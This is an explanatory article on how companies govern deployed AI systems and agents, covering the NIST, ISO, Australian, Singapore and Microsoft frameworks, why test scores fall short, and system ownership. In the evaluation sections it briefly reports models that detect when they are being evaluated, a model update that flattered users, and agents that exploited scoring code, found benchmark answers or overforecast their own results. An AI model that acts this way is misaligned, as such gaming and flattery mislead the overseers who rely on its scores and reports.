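# How companies govern the AI systems and agents they deploy

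## What does a company govern when it puts an AI system to use?

Corporate AI governance is the set of roles, rules and checks a company uses to decide whether to deploy an AI system, under what conditions, and when to retire it. It applies to a bank's credit-scoring software and a hospital's scheduling tool as much as to a chatbot. The company must judge whether a particular system is fit for a particular job. That is a narrower problem than those of AI safety researchers, who study how to build models that behave as their makers intend, and legislators, who set legal requirements for everyone.

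### Models, systems and agents

A *model* is the trained component that turns an input into an output. Companies usually deploy it as part of an *AI system*, which also includes instructions, data, tools, software, users and safeguards. The definition includes users because a system's risk depends partly on who operates it, how people use it and in what setting. For this reason, the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical".

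An online shop that receives 100,000 refund requests a month might give them to a refund agent. The agent reads each request, checks the order, and then pays the refund, refuses it or passes the case to a person. It runs on a large language model that the shop rents from an AI company. The shop is responsible for the rest of the system: the refund policy that the model receives as instructions, the access to the order database, the connection to the payment service, the queue where staff pick up difficult cases, and the log of what the agent did. If the shop raises the limit on the payment connection from $50 to $500, it has a different system, even though the model is the same.

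A company needs to govern each AI system in the particular use it is put to. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* uses a chatbot as an example. The risk is low while the chatbot answers simple questions in business hours and a staff member is able to watch. The risk grows once the same chatbot answers harder questions day and night with nobody watching. The Australian Government therefore advises organisations to review each use separately and to keep a register of every model and system that records, among other things, its purpose, limitations, test results and the people accountable for it.

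The shop could have bought a simpler system, such as a *predictive model*, which only estimates a quantity. Given a customer's order history, it might estimate the probability that a claim is fraudulent, and a clerk would then decide whether to pay. The clerk may catch a wrong estimate before deciding, but when the refund agent makes a mistake, it has already paid the customer or refused the claim.

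An *agent* is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that experts have not agreed on a definition, but this one is close to the common features it lists. In IMDA's breakdown, an agent has a model, instructions and sometimes a memory, as most applications of language models do. It also has the ability to plan, tools for acting on other systems, and protocols, which are standard ways of communicating with those tools and with other agents. In the May 2026 version, IMDA added controls and logging to its list of core components. This was a sensible change because it makes the safeguards part of the system that a company designs and tests.

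An agent's *action-space* is the set of actions that its tools and permissions allow. Its *autonomy* is how much freedom it has to decide how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The two vary independently. A refund agent that can read orders and draft replies, but cannot pay, has a small action-space however freely it plans. One that can pay out $500 but must follow a fixed checklist has a larger action-space and little autonomy. A company can therefore make an agent safer by removing a permission or tightening a procedure, and removing a permission is usually easier to verify.

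Who built what also matters. The *developer* is the organisation that builds a model or system, and the *deployer* is the one that puts it to use. The Australian Government further divides developers into those who make models and those who make systems. In the refund example, the AI company is the model developer, and the shop is both the system developer and the deployer. If the shop had bought a finished agent from a vendor, it would be only a deployer and would see less of how the agent works. IMDA lists this loss of visibility and control as a factor that makes harm more likely. The vendor cannot know about the shop's refund policy or customers unless the shop tells it, so neither party can assess the system alone.

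### From values to operating principles

Many companies start from a statement of values, such as "AI should be fair." Microsoft's AI principles include "People should be accountable for AI systems." Nobody could inspect the refund agent and establish whether the shop had complied with either statement. An *operating principle*, by contrast, states what people must or must not do in terms that somebody else can check. One example is "No system runs without a named owner," which an auditor can test in a few minutes by looking for blanks in the register.

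Values remain necessary, because a company can follow an operating principle without serving its purpose. The shop could name as the agent's owner a manager who has never looked at its log and has no power to switch it off. That would satisfy the rule, and only the value behind the rule explains what is wrong. The Australian Government advises organisations to define the competencies and authority of each accountable person and to provide the necessary resources, which narrows this loophole. Turning fairness into an operating principle takes even more work. The shop might compare each month how often the agent refuses customers who write in Spanish and customers who write in English. Someone would have to decide in advance how large a gap will trigger an investigation, because the value of fairness doesn't specify a threshold.

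Five operating principles recur in official frameworks and in companies' accounts of their own practice:

- Ownership: every deployed system has a *system owner*, a named person who answers for it and can have it stopped.
- Control in proportion to risk: the more harm a system could do, the stricter the controls on it, which companies usually arrange by sorting uses into *risk tiers*, each with its own required set.
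- Evaluation: nobody launches a system until there is evidence that it does its particular job acceptably.
- Staged rollout: a system reaches more users, tasks or permissions step by step, with a check at each step.
- Monitoring: people go on measuring the system and its effects for as long as it is in use, and act on what they find.

### Where the principles came from

Banking is the oldest source of the practices companies use to govern AI. Banks have long used statistical models to grant loans and estimate losses, and a faulty model can cost money for years before anyone notices. Model risk management developed in response, and US regulators set it out in guidance in 2011. A bank keeps an inventory of its models, examines the important ones more closely, and has people who did not build a model test it, which is called *independent validation*. Most of what companies now do about ownership,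 proportionate control and evaluation has a clear precedent in these practices.

Staged rollout and much of monitoring come from software engineering. A team that first releases a new version to a small share of users can watch for errors and return to the old version (*rollback*) before most customers notice anything. Machine-learning engineers adapted these practices under the name MLOps, short for machine learning operations. The practices don't fit machine learning perfectly. Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Application Operations* that a company can usually predict what commissioned software will do once the requirements are written, while a machine-learning project is more of a gamble, and only data can show whether it will work. They propose that teams first state the expected benefit, then move from proof of concept to a minimal product to full rollout, with a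 threshold fixed in advance for each step.

Jönsson and colleagues also criticise most MLOps frameworks for stopping once engineers have deployed a model and put it under technical monitoring. They argue that a system's value lies in how it changes real work, so even a threshold set in advance is provisional until the system is in use. Their evidence comes from interviews, workshops and surveys in a Swedish consortium whose members include Volvo Group and the Swedish Tax Agency. It is a good record of what practitioners consider sound practice, but it does not compare organisations that work this way with those that don't.

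The third source is the AI ethics statements of the 2010s, in which companies and international bodies listed values such as fairness, transparency and accountability. The statements contained little procedure, but later definitions and rules drew on them. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from a 2019 recommendation of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Microsoft's AI principles informed the first version of its internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, also in 2019, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

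### The main frameworks

NIST publishes the best-known framework. A 2020 act of the US Congress directed the agency to produce it for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI, and version 1.0 came out on 26 January 2023. The framework divides the work into four functions. *Govern* covers a company's policies and responsibilities and applies at every stage, while the other three apply to particular systems. To *map* the refund agent, the shop records what the agent is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. To *measure* it, staff test for those failures and keep track of them. To *manage* it, they decide what to do about each risk, which may mean accepting it.

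NIST intended the framework to suit organisations of any size in any sector, so the shop must decide for itself how many wrong refunds are too many. NIST provides some of the detail in supplements. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a profile for generative AI from July 2024 and a concept note from April 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure. The agency is also revising the main text. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

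The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 as a *management system standard*, a set of requirements for how an organisation runs itself. ISO (2023) describes a four-step cycle, Plan-Do-Check-Act, in which the organisation sets objectives and processes, carries them out, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can adopt the standard and, unlike with NIST's framework, be certified against it. *ISO 42001 Explained*, from the certification company DQS, describes certification by an accredited outside body as the most widely recognised way to demonstrate conformity. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* explains that the certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance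 audit in each of the second and third. Since July 2025, another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for the certification bodies themselves (ISO, 2025).

A buyer should read such a certificate narrowly. ISO explains that the standard addresses the management of AI across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". The refund shop could hold a valid certificate while its agent paid the wrong people every day. The auditors would have confirmed only that the shop has a working procedure for finding and correcting such errors, which is still worth having.

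The Australian guidance is closer to a checklist. It comes in two versions, one covering the foundations for organisations early in their use of AI and a fuller one for teams that build or customise systems, use AI in more complex ways or manage higher-risk uses. The fuller version has six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan accordingly, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. Under each practice, the Australian Government lists numbered actions and marks those meant for developers. One action, for example, links ownership to evaluation by requiring the accountable person's documented authorisation to deploy, with reasons, based on test results. Staged rollout is not one of the six practices.

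Singapore's framework is the only one of the four that deals specifically with agents. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. It is for organisations that deploy agents, whether built or bought, and has four dimensions: assess and bound the risks upfront, make humans meaningfully accountable, implement technical controls and processes, and enable end-user responsibility. This framework does include gradual rollout, along with continuous monitoring, on the grounds that nobody can anticipate every risk of an agent before launch. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer-support agent offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Both agents work as designed, but the customer is caught between them. A company that reviewed the two agents separately could easily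 miss the conflict.

Companies also write their own standards. Microsoft updated its Responsible AI Standard in 2022, added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and has now rebuilt the whole document. The new version has a Developer Chapter for the models, platforms and applications that Microsoft builds and, for the first time, a Deployer Chapter for other companies' AI applications that it uses. Core requirements apply to every technology at a given layer. Scenario requirements add to these in specific cases, such as agents or the most advanced models, so Microsoft can revise its rules for agents without changing the rest. Microsoft aligns the work with NIST's four functions and adds a central review before release.

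Microsoft reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of Sensitive Uses, its term for uses that could seriously affect a person's life opportunities, safety or human rights. These counts show that the company applies its standard on a large scale, but they don't measure whether the products became safer.

| Framework | Who wrote it | Whom it addresses | Structure | Does it bind? |
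|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (2023, under revision) | NIST, a US federal agency | Any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI | Four functions: govern, map, measure, manage | No, voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | ISO and IEC, international standards bodies | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Management system on the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle | No, but outside auditors can certify conformity |
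| Guidance for AI adoption, implementation version | Australian Government | Teams with complex or higher-risk uses, or that build or customise AI | Six practices with numbered actions | No, though it refers to laws that do |
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, version 1.5 (2026) | IMDA, a Singapore government authority | Organisations that deploy agents, built or bought | Four dimensions | No, a "living document" of best practice |
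| Responsible AI Standard, current version | Microsoft | Microsoft's own teams | Developer and Deployer chapters, core and scenario requirements | Inside Microsoft only |

A company can ignore the first four without breaking the law. Its legal duties come from other sources, including privacy statutes and, in Europe, the EU AI Act. Commercial pressure can have a similar effect, as when a large customer makes ISO certification a condition of purchase. A company can also set binding rules for itself without a law or framework. For example, the shop's payments team can enforce the ownership rule by refusing to issue credentials to any agent without an owner in the register.

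## Why is a good test score not enough to justify deployment?

A published test score is evidence only of how a model answers a fixed set of test cases. The shop has to decide whether to let a whole system, with the model connected to its order database and payment service, handle its customers and money. Evaluation can look like the easiest of the five operating principles to satisfy because most commercial models come with published scores, but even the top score on a leaderboard covers only the model.

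### What a test score estimates

To score a model, a tester collects cases with known correct answers, runs the model on each one and gives every output a *loss*, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The score is the average loss over n cases:

score = (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + lossₙ) / n

In the simplest version, the loss is 0 for a correct output and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus that rate. The test cases are a sample from a population of possible cases, the *test distribution*, and the score estimates the model's average loss over that population. Adding cases makes the estimate more precise, but it still applies only to that population. If the test contains only polite, complete requests in English, ten thousand more of them won't show how the model handles an angry message in Spanish about two orders at once.

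*Offline evaluation* tests a system on stored or simulated cases before it affects real users. To decide whether to deploy, the shop must also know what its customers really send, including blurred photographs and lies, and estimate the cost of each kind of error. At the shop's volume, an error that occurs once in 10,000 requests will occur about ten times a month. People also change their behavior in response to a system: customers may learn which stories get a refund, and staff who see the agent succeed may stop checking it. Reactions are hard to test for, as OpenAI found in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had done well in tests but flattered users. Finally, new products, policies and frauds gradually make real requests less like the test cases, which is a form of *drift*.

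In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call pre-deployment testing valuable but note that it mostly takes place in controlled settings, which cannot account for the dynamics of real use. They add that the same input can produce different behaviour on different occasions. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently once deployed.

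### What the errors cost

Suppose the shop tests two models on a representative sample of its own requests. Model A errs on 2% of them and model B on 4%. Some errors cost $5, such as sending a simple claim to a clerk who didn't need to see it. Others cost $500, such as refunding an expensive coat that the customer never returned. One in five of A's errors costs $500, compared with one in 50 of B's.

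| Per month, on 100,000 requests | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Errors that cost $500 | 400 | 80 |
| Errors that cost $5 | 1,600 | 3,920 |
| Cost of the $500 errors | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of the $5 errors | $8,000 | $19,600 |
| Total cost | $208,000 | $59,600 |

Model A has the better score but would cost the shop $148,400 more every month. The shop calculates each model's total by multiplying the number of requests by the rate and cost of each kind of error, then adding the results. Accuracy leaves out these costs, so it is a safe way to rank models only if their average errors cost about the same. The average error costs $104 with A and about $15 with B. A would be cheaper only if fewer than about 5% of its errors were expensive.

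The shop should improve the test by weighting each error by its cost, since a weighted score would rank Model B first. Rare errors would still be hard to measure. Model B makes an expensive error about eight times in 10,000 requests, so almost half of all 1,000-case tests would contain none.

The comparison also doesn't establish that B is fit to deploy. The shop has to compare the $59,600, plus the cost of running the agent, with what it now spends on clerks' wages and loses to their mistakes. It may also gain more by changing the system than by changing the model. If neither model could pay out more than $50 on a claim, an expensive error would cost at most $50, and the totals would fall to $28,000 for A and $23,600 for B, plus the wages of the staff who handle larger claims.

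### Small error rates over many steps

A refund can take an agent many steps, because looking up an order or a delivery record may involve several tool calls. Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability p, errors at different steps are independent, and any error spoils the result. The agent then completes a k-step task correctly with probability pᵏ. With 99% reliability per step, it would complete about 60.5% of 50-step tasks. To complete 95% of them, it would need about 99.9% reliability per step.

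Steps are not independent when what happens at one affects later ones. For example, an agent may notice that the order it found belongs to somebody else, and search again. If it repairs four-fifths of its errors before they do damage, the harmful error rate falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and the agent completes about 90% of its 50-step tasks. It can't repair every error, because some actions, such as a payment, may be impossible to reverse. Errors may also cluster. If an agent fails at every step on the same 1% of requests, perhaps those in a language it handles badly, its average reliability per step is still 99% and it completes 99% of tasks. That completion rate is higher, but the failures all affect the same customers.

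Real models show a mixture of the two patterns. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers ran every model six times on each question. They then calculated its accuracy on a single try and, as a stricter measure, the probability that it would answer all four versions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

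The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. The strict measure also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the strict measure. Each of the top models could solve at least one question in every family, so they failed because they were inconsistent, not because they lacked the ability.

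Gemini 4 Carbon answered correctly on a single try 95.6% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would answer all 16 questions in a family correctly only about 49% of the time, but the measured figure was 80.5%. The difference is mostly because a model that fails a question once tends to fail it again. Errors on different variants of a question were close to independent. Kelly and colleagues calculated that full independence between variants would have given 77.4%. A tester who finds that a model handles one wording reliably therefore shouldn't assume that it will handle another.

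The shop should choose its measure based on the task. If a customer sends one request and the agent answers in one step, single-try accuracy is the relevant figure. Consistency matters when many steps must all succeed, or when two customers with the same claim expect the same answer.

The percentages won't carry over to a refund desk, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a preliminary panel had got wrong, which makes the exam harder for models than ordinary requests would be. People made mistakes too, with individual raters getting 90.8% of the original questions right without tools. Two other results are of more practical use. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, which is a reason to be more careful with an agent that judges photographs of damaged goods than with one that only reads order records. When the researchers switched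 GPT-6.2 Astra from its highest reasoning setting to a low one, its strict score fell from 92.4% to 74.3%, so a company that tests a model at the highest setting can't rely on that score if it deploys the model at a cheaper one.

### When a better model does not bring better results

Booking.com, the online travel agency, has published a comparison of its models' test scores with their business results. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) draws on about 150 models that served the company's customers. Booking.com judges a new model by a randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns visitors to the new version or the old one.

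Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports that, for 23 models that classify or rank things, the company compared the improvement in offline score with the change in conversion rate, the share of visitors who book. The correlation was −0.1, where 1 means that the two rise together perfectly and 0 means no linear relation. With 23 comparisons, a 90% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.3, so the data don't show that better models did harm, but they make it unlikely that the size of an offline gain was a good guide to the size of the business gain. Part of the reason may be that the company was mostly making modest improvements to models that already worked, and a relationship is hard to see over a narrow range.

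Bernardi and colleagues offer four explanations for why a better model may not produce better business results. The first is that an earlier model may already have captured most of the available value. The second is that successive models agree on more and more visitors as they improve, so a new one changes little for most people. The third is that very accurate predictions can unsettle customers. The fourth, which matters most for governance, is that a model can improve a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for the result a company wants, without improving the result itself. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was viewing. Visitors clicked more, presumably to compare the hotels, but were overwhelmed by choice and booked less.

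An accuracy score also doesn't measure speed. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a blog summary of the paper, describes an experiment in which Booking.com deliberately slowed its responses by about 30% and lost about 0.5% in conversion. A more accurate model that needs more computation could easily lose more bookings than it gains.

Despite this, Booking.com kept using machine learning. According to the same summary, its machine-learning projects tended to bring higher returns than its other successful projects. By 2024 the company was running more than 480 models that made 400 billion predictions a day, and in 2025 it moved on to agentic systems (InfoQ, 2026).

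Later evidence from Amazon is much more favorable to offline tests. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, compared 114 pairs of ranking models by mixing both models' results into a single list for each shopper and counting which model's products sold. They then checked how often each of 36 offline measures gave the better-selling model the higher score. For the 101 pairs with a statistically significant difference in sales, the best measures were right 97% of the time and the worst 66%, compared with 50% by chance. The best measures scored rankings using customers' actual purchases, while the weaker ones used estimated probabilities of purchase.

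The Amazon and Booking.com results are compatible because Wang and colleagues asked only which of two models was better, while the Booking.com figure compares the sizes of the gains. Amazon's best tests also used recent queries from the same search engine and measured almost the same thing as the business result. Offline scores seem to predict real results well when the test cases and the loss are both close to the real ones. A company can check how close they are by keeping a record of both.

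Proxies are still a problem. *OptiCover* (2026) describes Airbnb's randomised tests of a model that chooses a listing's cover photo. Engineers had trained it on which photos attracted clicks on the home page, then tried it on search results. They concluded that more engagement did not necessarily lead to more bookings. In the refund example, the number of conversations that end without a complaint would be a similar proxy, since an agent could improve it by granting every refund request.

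### A sepsis model in other people's hospitals

In medicine, the gap between a model's test results and its performance in use can do more damage. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US health-records software company, released a model that estimates every 15 minutes how likely a hospital patient is to develop sepsis. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

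Medical researchers usually score such models by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at their own hospital. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), the model caught 33% of sepsis cases at the alert threshold the Michigan researchers examined, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

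Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses. Epic and the researchers also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. Epic had defined its onset using billing codes, which are convenient because hospitals already store them. The researchers used a clinical definition that they considered more meaningful to patients, though one of them acknowledged in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong.

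The model may also have received credit for what doctors already knew. Its inputs included antibiotic use, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. If the risk score rises only after that, the model looks accurate in a test even though its alert is useless. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024), suspected that some of the model's data encoded clinicians' own suspicions.

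Further studies confirmed the low scores and found large differences between hospitals. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies with 922,754 patients and got an average AUC of 0.65, with individual sites between 0.54 and 0.72. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital could not have learned its own AUC from a national average or the developer's brochure.

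Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had each adjusted it. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version, running silently alongside, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The improvement is clear, and it came after outsiders had published the first version's weaknesses.

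Even so, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that the new version caught within the following 12 hours. The risk score at which it caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold might miss many patients or give its nurses too many alerts. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure whether fewer patients died. As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

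Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show that a model's measured performance can depend heavily on whether evaluators score patients or individual predictions. They tested the second version of the model, without local adjustment, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, as most studies do, but 0.62 when they judged successive predictions by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The number of false alerts for each true one also rose from 6 to 24. Many hospitals let staff mute repeated alerts. With eight hours of muting after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance, probably because early false alerts silenced later, correct ones.

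The drop would probably be smaller in a hospital that had adjusted the model, since Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 using a similar method. But muting is a sensible reaction to too many alerts, and a test of the model alone would not have included it.

### Agents on benchmarks and at work

A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks for comparing systems. Benchmarks for agents involve longer and more realistic work than most older tests, but similar gaps appear. The best evidence comes from software, where automated tests can check whether a change to a program works. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) reports an experiment by David Rein in which software maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by AI. Their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated scores on SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, which shows that maintainers can reject code that passes every test.

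Benchmark tasks also tend to come with more detailed instructions than those from real users, who might describe a problem in six words. *RealSWE* (2026) rewrote coding tasks to be as sparse as real users' requests, and all seven models tested solved fewer of them. The agents took somewhat more steps, apparently to find the missing information, but this did not make up the loss. The ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro moving from fourth place to second. A company that chose a model by its leaderboard position could therefore have picked the wrong one for its own users.

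The gap between test scores and real performance depends on how far the real cases differ from the test cases. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), agents worked on engineering problems with some example cases in view, and the researchers then scored the results on hidden cases. The three strongest models scored 64 on the visible cases and 48 on the hidden ones. In five of the nine tasks where both kinds of case came from the same source, the gap was at most 3.1 points. It was far larger in two tasks that required a solution to work on new machines or in new regions, where the agents forecast hidden scores of 75 to 82 and got 24 to 33. We would expect this pattern if a test score estimates performance on only one population of cases. The missed forecasts are also a reason not to accept an agent's own prediction of how well its work will perform on new cases.

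An agent can also earn a score that it doesn't deserve. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents that found the benchmark's answers or exploited the scoring code. In other cases, a missing tool or a rigid scoring rule makes a capable agent fail. The paper recommends reading the logs of what agents did. Reading the refund agent's logs could reveal, for example, that it got the right answer without checking the order.

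Even a sound benchmark may cover the wrong work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) found systematic mismatches between the work developers focus their agents on and the work that employs most people and holds most economic value. Companies seem to be aware of the problem. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies and found that 63% had low confidence in their ability to judge whether a model update improved their product. About 26% had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. The sample is small, but these companies specialise in AI, and companies that don't are unlikely to be better organised.

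### What test scores are good for

Tests are still useful despite these failures. They can be run without customers; Kelly and colleagues collected 58,752 answers from 18 models this way. A company can also repeat the same cases after every change to see what got worse, and can compare many candidates on the same scale. Wang and colleagues could compare all 6,328 possible pairs of their 113 ranking models offline, while their live experiments covered 114 pairs. Live experiments need many customers to produce a clear result, and a bad model can drive some of those customers away.

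A bad score is often more decisive than a good one. If a model misreads the refund policy in clean, simple cases, the shop has little reason to expect it to do better with messy ones. After checking the logs in case the test is at fault, the shop can reject the model before anyone loses money. A good score is a reason to seek more demanding evidence, which can also come from a test. Hospitals could have learned the first sepsis model's weaknesses by running it silently on their own patients.

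The two judgements therefore belong together, but they differ in what people judge, on what evidence, and what they can conclude.

| | Test performance | Fitness for deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A model, or a system in a test set-up | A whole AI system in one particular use, with its users, volume and safeguards |
| Evidence | Average loss on a set of test cases | Test scores, results on the company's own cases, the cost of each kind of error, people's reactions, and a comparison with the present process |
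| Time | When someone runs the test, for one version | Before launch, and again as the system, its users or its inputs change |
| Decider | The tester, often the developer or an outside researcher | The system owner at the deployer |
| Possible outcomes | A score, a rank, or a pass or fail | Deploy, deploy with limits, change and test again, reject, or later withdraw |

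## Who answers for a deployed AI system?

The system owner answers for a deployed AI system within the company, but the company itself usually answers for it to customers, courts and regulators, even when another firm built it. The company names an owner to make sure somebody is doing the work it will have to account for.

### What an owner needs

The owner should be one person, with a deputy for holidays, because each member of a committee can assume that another is watching. For the refund agent, the head of customer service is a sensible choice because they can judge whether a refusal was fair, and wrong refunds come out of their department's budget, though an engineer would know the software better.

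The owner must be able to stop the system without asking permission. Houlihan argues in *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice* that human oversight requires both the authority and the ability to stop an action. An owner can easily have the authority but not the ability, for instance if only one engineer knows how to revoke the refund agent's payment credentials. The shop also needs a fallback, because stopping the agent would send more than 3,000 requests a day to its clerks, and an owner who knows they can't cope will hesitate to stop it.

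Upkeep needs its own budget. If the agent makes 100,000 decisions a month, rechecking 1% of them at three minutes each would take staff 50 hours, and retesting the system after a model update would take more time. Companies often fund software as a project that ends at launch, which leaves no staff time for this work.

Finally, the owner must accept or refuse the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after the controls are in place. IMDA says that agents always carry some remaining risk and that the organisation must decide whether it is tolerable. With payments capped at $50, the cheaper of the two models compared earlier could still cost the shop up to $23,600 a month in errors. The owner might accept that risk in writing until the end of March, or refuse it and keep the clerks. Putting the acceptance in writing forces the owner to state an amount and an end date, and leaves a record of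 who knew what. An executive should decide on larger risks, because a department head shouldn't be able to put the whole company at risk.

### Why the inventory comes first

A company can't make anyone responsible for an AI system it doesn't know it has. IBM, which sells AI governance software, worked with Oxford Economics to survey 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 geographies between January and April 2026 (IBM, 2026). Seventy percent said that teams across the business were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track.

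Companies also acquire some AI systems without deciding to buy them. Houlihan points out that AI increasingly comes as a new feature in online software a company already uses, so an assessment made at the time of purchase may reveal little about the feature's risks. An inventory that relies on teams to register their own systems will miss many of these features. Checking it against invoices, access credentials and suppliers' release notes can help find them.

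The Australian Government recommends that a register entry also cover a system's origin, updates, components, underlying data, acceptance criteria, risk treatment plan and review dates, along with any audit requirements. The entry below adds how to stop the system and who accepted the residual risk, because people will want to know both quickly when something goes wrong.

| Field | Entry for the refund agent |
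|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide refund requests for online orders under the current refund policy |
| Owner and deputy | Head of customer service; returns manager |
| How to stop it | Either person revokes the payment credentials, and requests go to the clerks |
| Model and supplier | Rented language model, with its version, last update and contract |
| Components and access | Order database (read only), payment service (up to $50), staff queue, log |
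| Test data | 10,000 past requests, with their dates and source |
| Known limitations | Weak on photographs of damage; few Spanish messages in the test |
| Acceptance criterion and result | At most 10 expensive errors in the test; the agent made 8 |
| Main risks and controls | Overpayment: $50 limit. Wrong refusal: appeal to a clerk |
| Residual risk | Owner accepted up to $23,600 a month in errors until 31 March |
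| Next audit and review | Audit in June; review on 15 March, or after any change of model, policy or permissions |

### Who does the rest of the work

The owner answers for the system but does only a small part of the work. The board decides how much risk the company will take and which uses it rules out. An executive turns those decisions into policy, provides the money and settles disputes. Builders design, test, monitor and repair the system. Security staff set minimum safeguards and attack the system to find its weaknesses. Users complete their training, follow the rules and report faults. IMDA's example divides the work similarly among four groups: leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. The example has no separate group for validation or internal audit, which banks consider essential.

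Banks usually arrange these roles in the *three lines model*, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020. The first line is the people who run a system and manage its risks day to day, including its owner and builders. The second line, which normally includes independent validators, sets the rules and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, reports to the board and checks whether the other two are doing their jobs.

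At the shop, the builders might test the agent and report errors on 4% of requests. A validator would repeat the test on new requests and ask why the builders' test contained so few Spanish messages. A year later, an auditor would check that the validation took place before launch and that the owner acted on the findings. Security staff who configure the agent's access are in the first line, while those who write the access rules for the whole company are in the second.

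In their 2011 guidance on model risk, US banking regulators asked for "effective challenge" of models and said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Independence matters because a builder whose bonus depends on the launch has a reason to interpret an ambiguous result favorably. A validator without expertise has to rely on the builders' summary, and one who cannot block a launch may raise a correct objection and have it ignored. The University of Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model were independent and expert, but hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the model by the time they published.

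A validator who has the power to block and gets blamed for failures but not for delays will tend to block too much. An executive should therefore be able to overrule the validator if the executive gives written reasons and accepts the risk. A small company can borrow a validator from another department or hire one from outside.

### How PwC Singapore divides the duties

IMDA's framework includes a rare published example of such a division. PwC Singapore built a system of three agents that drafts the research and analysis sections of internal reports. A *use case owner* confirms that the system serves a legitimate need, and remains accountable for its responsible use and for human oversight. The Technology Risk Management Team helps assess risks and advises on controls, such as access rights. The AI Factory, PwC Singapore's development team, builds the system, sets its guardrails, watches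 for model changes and manages updates. Users must check and approve the drafts before relying on them.

The shop can copy most of this, though not the last duty.

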